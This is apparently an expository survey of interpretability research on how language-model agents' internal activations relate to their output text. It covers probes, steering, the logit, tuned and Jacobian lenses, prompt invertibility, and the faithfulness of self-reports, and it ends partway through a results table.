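# How Language-Model Agents Put Their Internal Representations into Words

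## Internal states, words and faithful expression

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its input and output are words, but everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have learned to record those numbers, find recognisable information in them, and alter them while a model is running. This work belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It gives researchers a way to investigate by experiment something that is otherwise hard to study, which is how a sentence that a model produces about a task, or about itself, relates to the numbers computed before it.

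The question matters most for agents, which are models that software runs repeatedly so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. People who check on an agent mostly read its answers, written reasoning, notes and explanations of what went wrong. This text helps them check the agent only to the extent that it reflects what the network computed.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

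A model's software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

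To generate text, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, often several thousand numbers long, for each token position. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands there. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position without consulting any other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

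$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition (the formula leaves out some rescaling). Unrolled, this makes the vector at any layer equal to the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution, but only by adding its opposite.

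According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is also the only channel that carries information between parts of the network across layers and positions. Attention uses only the vectors at the current and earlier positions, so the vector at the last token can hold information about the entire text so far. An activation, or internal state, is the value of the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

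### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code that assembles a prompt, runs the model and checks the output for a request to use a tool, for example to search the web or execute a command. If there is one, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing repeats until the task ends.

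The model has no memory between runs, so unless someone retrains it, information about anything that has happened since training has to arrive through its input. Harnesses therefore store the memory outside the model. They feed back the conversation so far, often shortened, or keep notes that the model can fetch later through a tool call. Some also store vectors, which help to find passages of similar meaning, but usually only text passes from one run to the next. An activation from an earlier run affects a later one only if the model wrote something that depended on it, or if the harness supplies the same text again and the model recomputes the activation.

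### Concepts as directions

A single coordinate of an activation rarely means anything by itself. Barez and colleagues give two reasons to look for meaning elsewhere. The arithmetic of the residual stream doesn't single out individual coordinates. Models also seem to represent more concepts than there are coordinates, an idea called superposition, which would force concepts to share coordinates.

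Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns of proportions across all the coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to such a direction, $\phi$. If so, the projection $\phi^\top h$, a single number, should measure how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept.

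The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The weak form covers only some concepts and is a much safer claim. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a good approximation in some settings, but they list counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They use "concept" for any reusable unit of information in the network, whether or not people have a name for it, so the term can include information that a model computes with but that no short description captures.

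### Probing, steering and patching a silent choice

A simple task from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows how researchers get at such contents. The prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to think of a sport and then to name it in a single word. The interesting moment is the colon just before the name. Suppose the next word is going to be "Soccer". No sport has appeared in the text yet, so if the choice already exists, it exists in the activations. ("Think" is shorthand here for whatever computation settles the answer.)

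A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from activations. To build one for this task, an experimenter would run many variants of the prompt, record the activation at the colon each time, and label it with the sport that the model went on to name. The next step is to fit weights $W$ and $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

predicts the label, where $g$ turns raw scores into probabilities. The test is whether the probe also gets the sport right on runs that played no part in the fitting. Simple probes are preferable, since a powerful one may learn to work out the answer from scraps instead of finding it ready-made. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels as well, and to credit the activations only with the accuracy above that baseline.

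Steering changes the activation without changing the prompt. The experimenter adds a chosen vector $v$ at some strength $\alpha$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and lets the remaining layers run. One popular way to choose $v$ is to subtract the average activation of one group of runs from that of another. In this example, the experimenter subtracts the soccer average from the rugby average. If the model now writes "Rugby", the direction has some causal influence on the answer.

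Patching replaces where steering adds. The experimenter takes an activation, or part of one, from a run in which the model was about to name rugby, and puts it in the same place in the soccer run. The size of the effect is the change in some measure $M$ of the output, such as the score of the token "Soccer":

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

Gurnee and colleagues use a related but narrower method. They find one direction for soccer and one for rugby, swap the amounts of the two in the activation, and leave the rest unchanged.

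Both interventions can give misleading results. A steering vector may disturb several concepts at once, so the answer may change for reasons that have little to do with the concept being studied. A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

### Three kinds of expression

An expression map is anything that turns an internal state into words, or into a probability distribution over words. The sport example can produce three quite different kinds of text.

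Task words are the words a model writes in doing a task, such as "Soccer" in this example. They also include program code, tool calls and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Task words don't have to be about the model. "Soccer" depends on an activation, but it names a sport and doesn't describe the activation.

A self-report describes, or purports to describe, an internal state. If a model has answered "Soccer" and is then asked which sport it had in mind before answering, or why it chose that one, its reply is a claim about an earlier state or process. The model may produce a correct reply by drawing on that state or process, or by relying on the transcript, where "Soccer" already appears, and on what its training text contained about how people explain their choices.

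The remaining kind of description comes from a separate model, a verbaliser, which receives the activation itself as a vector and writes something like "about to name soccer". In LatentQA, one method that Barez and colleagues describe, developers run a model on a prompt that contains a known instruction, record its activations, and pair these with questions and answers about the instruction. They then train the verbaliser to answer correctly from only the activation and the question. The verbaliser commonly starts as a copy of the model under study. It too may take a shortcut, by reconstructing the original prompt from the activation and inferring a likely description from that.

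### Faithful and plausible

All of these texts can read well and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two standards that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness was a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce what a person would say, but nothing in its training ties that to the model's decision.

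Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached its answers.

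An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will fail on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked the field to stop judging explanations as either faithful or unfaithful, and instead to measure how faithful they are for particular tasks or ranges of input. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and rely on proxy tests that make different assumptions and may disagree.

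Strictly speaking, the bare answer "Soccer" is neither faithful nor unfaithful, because it makes no claim about the model. Self-reports and verbaliser descriptions do make such claims. Written reasoning falls in between, and the standard of faithfulness applies to it to the extent that readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### Present, used, sayable, true

Discussions of what a model "knows" or "thinks" tend to run four questions together.

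Something is present in a model's activations when they carry information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses a standard example: smoke carries information about fire. In the same sense, the activation at the colon may carry information about the sport that comes next, and probes test whether it does. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that what else follows from a successful probe is less obvious than it looks.

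In particular, it does not follow that the network uses the information. It may be left over from an earlier step, and later layers may never use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that one of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation is that the system must use the information in performing its task. van Duijn and colleagues call the gap between information being present and being used the causal gap. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as steering or patching.

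Whether a model can put a content into words is a separate question. A network can track the current word's part of speech and use it to continue the sentence without coming close to outputting the word "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues distinguish verbalisable contents, which the model could put into words if the occasion arose, from those that only happen to come out in one particular context. The soccer choice might be verbalisable even in a run where nobody asks about it.

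A faithful report must also be true of the model's internal state. "I had already chosen soccer at the colon" is a claim about an activation, whereas "A soccer team has eleven players" is a claim about the world, and its truth is irrelevant here. The claim about the activation requires more than the presence of the concept *soccer*. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that standard probing finds concepts, such as *cat*, while a statement needs a whole proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. A trace of soccer in the activation could come from the chosen sport, a rejected candidate, or a word earlier in the prompt. The report claims only the first of these, but a probe for soccer may respond to all three.

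### What it would take to check the mapping

The central question is whether an expression map, which takes internal states to texts, preserves any structure. Structure here roughly means relations among states, such as resembling each other, differing by a certain vector, or having the same effect on the rest of the network. The map preserves such a relation if a corresponding relation holds among the texts.

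Descriptions of a model's activations are hard to check because nobody has independent access to what the model "means". Even the labels for probes and the training answers for verbalisers are human words that people chose based on the prompt or the output. If a description agrees with its label, that may show only that the same words were used to produce the description and to check it.

Experimenters can partly test descriptions without knowing what an activation means, by comparing the descriptions of related activations. They can check whether two nearly identical activations receive the same description, or whether replacing soccer with rugby inside an activation changes only that part of the description. Jacovi and Goldberg found an early form of this idea among the assumptions behind existing tests, which was that a method is suspect if it gives different explanations for similar inputs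 and outputs. Interventions make the comparison more precise because the experimenter knows what changed.

A verbaliser can pass such a test and still give false descriptions. For example, one that writes "rugby" for every soccer state and "soccer" for every rugby state would preserve every relation between the two but describe each wrongly. Someone would find the error only by comparing the descriptions with the model's own next word.

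## How a hidden state becomes a word

A model writes one token at a time and repeats the same short calculation for each. The calculation starts from a single vector, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Everything else in the network affects the next token only through that vector.

### From the last vector to the next token

The first operation is normalisation. In one common version, the software divides every coordinate of the vector by the root mean square of all the coordinates, then multiplies each by a learned weight. The division brings the vector to a standard size, so doubling the original vector would make practically no difference to the output.

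Next comes the unembedding. The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every token gets a positive probability, however small. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities.

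Finally, the software picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature to make the distribution sharper or flatter.

Take a toy model with three tokens, whose rows are A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (1, 1), and leave out normalisation. Two different states give these results:

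| State | Scores of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4, 2, 3 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| (3, 0) | 6, 0, 3 | 0.95, 0.002, 0.05 |

Greedy decoding produces A in both cases, so a reader who sees only the A can't tell which state produced it. The two states give A different probabilities, so a reader who could sample a hundred times from each would get A about 67 times from the first and 95 times from the second.

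Even the full distribution may not identify the hidden state. The state (3, 2) gives scores of 6, 4 and 5, and the same probabilities as (2, 1), because the probabilities in this model depend only on the first coordinate minus the second. Real vocabularies have far more entries than the vector has coordinates, so a complete list of exact probabilities would normally determine the normalised vector, but not the length that normalisation removed.

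Greedy decoding divides the space of final states into regions, and all states in a region give the same token. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, drew a flat slice through this space for a small model, Qwen-2 0.5B. The state after "The quick brown fox" fell in the region for "jumps", and the state after "https://" fell in the region for "www". In the toy model, greedy decoding picks A when the first coordinate is larger and B when the second is. C never scores highest outright, because its score is always the average of the other two, but sampling can still produce it.

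### The token goes back in

After the software picks a token, it looks up that token's starting vector, places it at the next position and runs the layers again.

Attention in each layer can draw on what the previous layer computed at earlier positions, so a plan that existed halfway up the network at the word "brown" can still influence the word after "fox". But the last layer's output affects later text only through the token the software picks, because no later layer uses it. If the toy states (2, 1) and (3, 0) both lead to A, the difference between them is lost unless some of what caused it also exists in lower layers.

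### How much one token can carry

A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This limit also applies to each token in a message between agents. The actual amount is usually lower because a reader learns little from a predictable word. When the model samples its tokens, part of what the reader learns comes from the random draw rather than the hidden state.

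In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,860 tokens could carry.

But this is the amount of storage a computer sets aside for the vector, which is the same whatever the vector holds. With the weights fixed, the model computes the vector from the prompt, so the vector can't contain more information than the prompt. For a prompt of ten tokens, that is at most 170 bits. Most possible bit patterns never occur, and many that do differ too little to change what the network does next.

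Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can reproduce from one vector. They froze the model, put a single trainable vector in front of its input, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage. With Llama-3.1-8B this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with 99% accuracy. The model can predict much of ordinary English without the vector, so they also measured how far the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the passage. The reduction was about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the vector's nominal storage. It was similar for strings of random words, at about 4,500 bits.

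The result shows that the 17-bit limit applies to a single token. Given enough tokens, a model can express much more of one vector's contents. The result doesn't measure what ordinary activations hold, because an optimiser had shaped these input vectors for one purpose.

There is also a limit on which long texts can come out at all. A computer with finite precision can distinguish only so many prompts of a given length, and greedy decoding turns each of them into one output. For prompts made of $m$ vectors, Meyer and colleagues put the number of possible outputs at no more than

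$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $r$ bounds the size of the vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference to which the model responds. Meanwhile, every extra token of output multiplies the number of conceivable texts by the size of the vocabulary. Beyond a certain length, which grows in proportion to the prompt, almost no sequence is reachable by greedy decoding. Sampling could still hit on an unreachable sequence, but never with a probability above one half.

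### Different prompts, different states

An idealised transformer loses nothing about the prompt when it computes the hidden state, even though normalisation discards length and attention blends many positions into one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the map from prompts to final states at the last position is injective with probability one, which means that different prompts always give different states.

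The theorem assumes a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, in which each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. The theorem also assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

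The proof begins with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. One example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off everything except the starting vectors separates them. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy what is there.

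Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision, where two prompts share the same state. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once because there are only finitely many. Training keeps the probability at zero because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of possible weights that has volume into a set that has none.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found that all were real-analytic, but the activation function is only one component of a model. The list includes Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which send each token to a few selected subnetworks, and this hard selection is not analytic. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between states, so two states could differ by too little to affect any later layer.

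Experiments are needed to measure how large the gaps are. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-position states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

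They also tested how states relate to words by placing 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The next word was "dog" every time, but the final states in Llama-3.1-8B were still at least 6.2 apart, ten times the smallest gap in the general test.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the model's weights and the state at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded state. It then keeps that token and repeats the process for each later position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, it needs at most $T$ times the vocabulary size in trials, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On GPT-2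 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

According to the theorem, the last state alone also identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for doing so to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied what makes some tokens harder to recover. Their method gradually adjusts an input vector, which need not match any real token, to reproduce the recorded state, then searches for the nearest real tokens. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. This rose to 97.5% when they doubled the number of optimisation steps and checked up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a test of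 the same kind and was at least 27 times faster.

The failures were mostly words such as "the", "and" and "of". The vectors for these words lie close together, so a tiny error leads to the wrong word. Names, digits and technical terms have vectors that lie farther from their neighbors, and they were recovered almost perfectly. The activations contain all of this information, but some of it is much easier to extract.

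### What finite precision changes

The theorem doesn't cover the rounding that real computers do. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, and there are more possible prompts than that once prompts run beyond roughly 3,860 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B accepts much longer prompts, so some of them must share exactly the same final vector, which means the mapping from prompts to vectors can't be perfectly injective. No such pair turned up in the collision tests, but they covered a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

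Coarser rounding can produce enough collisions to observe in experiments. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) recorded activations from Llama and Qwen models on a sample drawn from 100,000 texts and rounded them to fewer bits. There were no collisions at the original 16 bits or at 8. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

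Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models. This is consistent with von Strauss's result because they rounded the weights, whereas von Strauss rounded the activations themselves. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network that still computes its activations at fine precision.

A simple condition guarantees that rounding is safe. If neighbouring permitted values are $\delta$ apart, each coordinate moves by at most $\delta/2$ and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states can meet only if together they close the gap between them. Rounding therefore creates no collisions as long as

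$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two states in the set. With 4,096 coordinates, the step must be less than one sixty-fourth of that distance.

### What invertibility does not mean

A model's next word is not enough to identify its internal state, because many different states can lead to the same word. The 10,000 prompts about the fox, for example, produced 10,000 distinct states but the same next word. The theorem behind the phrase "language models are invertible" covers only the earlier step, from text to states.

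Even without the theorem, the prompt and the weights together determine the state. Anyone who has both can rerun the model and obtain the vector, up to small numerical differences between machines. This includes states from the middle of a long answer, because the words written so far are part of the input. But being able to identify a state this way isn't the same as being able to describe it. Someone who has the weights and the instruction to think of a sport has everything that determines whether the activation at the colon favours soccer, and still doesn't know whether it does.

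How much information words lose about a hidden state depends on what the reader wants to know and what else the reader has. Someone who sees only the next token learns at most 17 bits about a state that may depend on thousands of words. Someone with the full transcript and the weights has all the information about the state but still has to extract it. A short English description leaves out most of the state's coordinates, but it is enough for a reader who wants to know which sport the model has chosen, as long as it names that sport correctly.

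Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found the same gap between identifying and explaining in a model's outputs. They instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They proved that, with enough unfiltered samples and under mild conditions, the true instruction accounts for the numbers better than any other. The numbers therefore identify the instruction, although a person would see only numbers. A search method built for the task recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Standard prompt-search methods that tried to find the instruction directly as text never did.

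### Reading the vector early: the logit lens

The final readout can also serve as an instrument. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist took activations from the middle of GPT-2 and applied the last steps to them straight away, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens skips a model's later layers and converts an intermediate hidden state directly into logits, the tokens' scores before the softmax. Because each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, skipping the later layers is the same as setting their contributions to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's actual output from one layer to the next.

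The lens works much less well in earlier layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it as informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish near the start. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), most of the lens's top guesses in early layers fall outside the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably because the guesses are little better than random, and nearly all tokens fall outside that group.

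One cause of the trouble is that the later layers' contributions don't average out to zero. Suppose the toy model has the state (1, 2) halfway through, and the later layers add (2, −2) in almost every context. The lens gives B a probability of 0.67, but the model goes on to (3, 0) and writes A. The lens would be off in the same direction in almost every context. Belrose and colleagues measured such a bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing the average probabilities from the lens with those from the final layer. The gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits.

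The other cause is that the network's format changes from layer to layer. A concept may have a different direction in layer 5 than in layer 30, and the unembedding fits only the last layer. In some layers, a few coordinates also vary extremely widely, which can distort the readout. Early layers may hold information that doesn't correspond to any word, such as a token's position in the text.

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both causes with the tuned lens. For each layer they trained a matrix $A_\ell$, to translate between formats, and a constant vector $b_\ell$, to stand in for the average contribution of the later layers:

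$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The lens was trained to predict the model's own final distribution rather than the correct next word, so training did not reward it for learning facts that the model itself wasn't going to use. Its predictions came closer to the final output in every model tested. Removing the directions that most affected the lens's predictions also tended to change the model's output a great deal, which is evidence that the lens and the model use similar features.

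SIPIT recovers whole prompts from early layers where the logit lens produces gibberish, so unreadable output from the lens is weak evidence that a layer lacks some information. Both the logit lens and the tuned lens also predict only the next token, while a model may represent a concept that it will put into words much later, or never. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies the tokens that an activation makes more likely now or later.

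## Which internal contents a model can put into words

The logit lens will usually find a word that a model is about to write, such as "Soccer". It is harder to find something that the model could name but has no immediate reason to. For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find such contents, and used it to test whether the model's reports and its silent reasoning depend on them.

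### The Jacobian lens

Take an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and add a very small vector $\delta$ to it. The remaining layers carry the disturbance to the end of the network, at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change in the final vector at position $t'$ is nearly linear:

$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

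The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, in which each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes with one coordinate of the earlier activation. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying the Jacobian by the unembedding gives the rate at which each token's score changes with each coordinate of that activation.

Because the network is not linear, every prompt and position has a different Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues took the average:

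$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over starting positions, over all positions from there onwards, and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens that resemble training text. The resulting matrix stands in for all the layers after $\ell$, and the ordinary readout follows:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

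Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The output is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to write now or later.

Averaging a direction's effect across passages separates what a model can say from what it is saying in a particular passage. Suppose a nudge along direction $p$ raises the score of "soccer" by 2 in one passage and by 1 in another, while a nudge along direction $q$ raises it by 4 in one and lowers it by 4 in the other. The effect of $q$ is larger in each passage, but it depends on how the model uses $q$ there, and it averages out to 0. The average for $p$ is 1.5, so $p$ disposes the model towards the word across contexts.

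Each token $w$ has a direction, the J-lens vector $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is essentially the token's row of the unembedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that averaging is linear, so $v_w$ is exactly the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average.

Including later positions matters too. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan". At "Jordan", a model retrieves much of its stored information about him, including basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next word is therefore unlikely to detect it. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens that ignore later positions did only slightly better than the logit lens in the Anthropic paper's tests.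 But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the large Jacobians are concentrated at the activation's own position and at a few special positions in the text, and proposed leaving the rest out of the average as noise.

One prompt had the answer "red", reached through the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, gave "red" from early in the middle layers onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the directions that best predict an answer may not be the ones the model uses to compute it.

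### The J-space

There are more tokens than coordinates, so J-lens vectors can usually be combined to produce any activation at all, and in many different ways. The J-space therefore has to be something narrower than everything they span. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors can produce with no negative weights:

$$\sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

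The limit $k$ is somewhat arbitrary and is usually 25 or below. An algorithm called gradient pursuit divides up an activation by searching for the combination closest to it. That combination is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time beyond what random directions would give, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Having 25 active vectors doesn't mean the model held 25 separate ideas. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens at any point, counting all layers together, and one or two in a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the lens after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to have represented the category through its members.

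The readouts also vary with depth. In roughly the first third of the network they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the next token instead. The interesting contents lie between about 38% and 92% of the way through. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

### Changing what the model reports

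The sport example from the first section belongs to a test with fourteen categories. At the position just before the answer, the J-lens ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as the model's own output did. To find out whether the model was relying on these directions, the experimenters exchanged the chosen item for another. With the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, they computed the amount $c$ of each in the activation and swapped the two amounts:

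$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

If the activation contains 5 units of soccer and 1 of rugby, the swap subtracts 4 units of $v_{\text{soccer}}$, adds 4 of $v_{\text{rugby}}$, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then said it had thought of rugby. The targets all came from outside the model's top ten candidates, and the swap brought them into the top five on 88% of trials.

A second test used a concept the model was not about to say. Following earlier work on introspection, the prompt told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The experimenters added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the user's message. In most trials the model named the injected concept when it reached the point of reporting one, and it did not say it earlier in its reply.

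Only attention can carry the concept from the user's message to the report. The experimenters found a set of attention heads, 1% of those in the middle layers, that copy J-lens directions from one position to another especially strongly. Switching them off cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

### Changing what the model works out

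The link shown so far between the lens and what the model writes is partly built in, because the method selects directions that make the model more likely to write a given word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. Tests are more informative when the altered word is not the one the model outputs.

Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to the question about legs from "8" to "6". When the lens showed "fight" as the upcoming rhyme in a couplet the model was writing, replacing it with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step for another produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

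In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step (such as "spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer (such as "8"), by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the intermediate swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8", the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda considers the earlier effect good evidence against that explanation, and also against the idea that France and Paris merely share a general "Frenchness". But on some prompts in Nanda's replication with an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well.

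The pattern is similar for arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21 reaching the top first, 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end.

The experimenters also tested the same swap on many questions. If the swap replaces France with China in the activations, the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This worked in 76 of 192 cases overall, including 42 of 48 for countries but none for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Failures were most common where the original concept had been weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens.

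### Splitting a concept in two

These swaps show that J-lens vectors are sufficient to change an answer, but another direction carrying the same concept might change it equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for a given concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce (the J-space part) and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

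For the reasoning questions, they did the same with the unspoken step, averaging activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. Here the J-space part, made from 25 vectors, held about 10 to 15%. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately.

| Swapped direction | Chosen item enters the top five outputs | Reasoning answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
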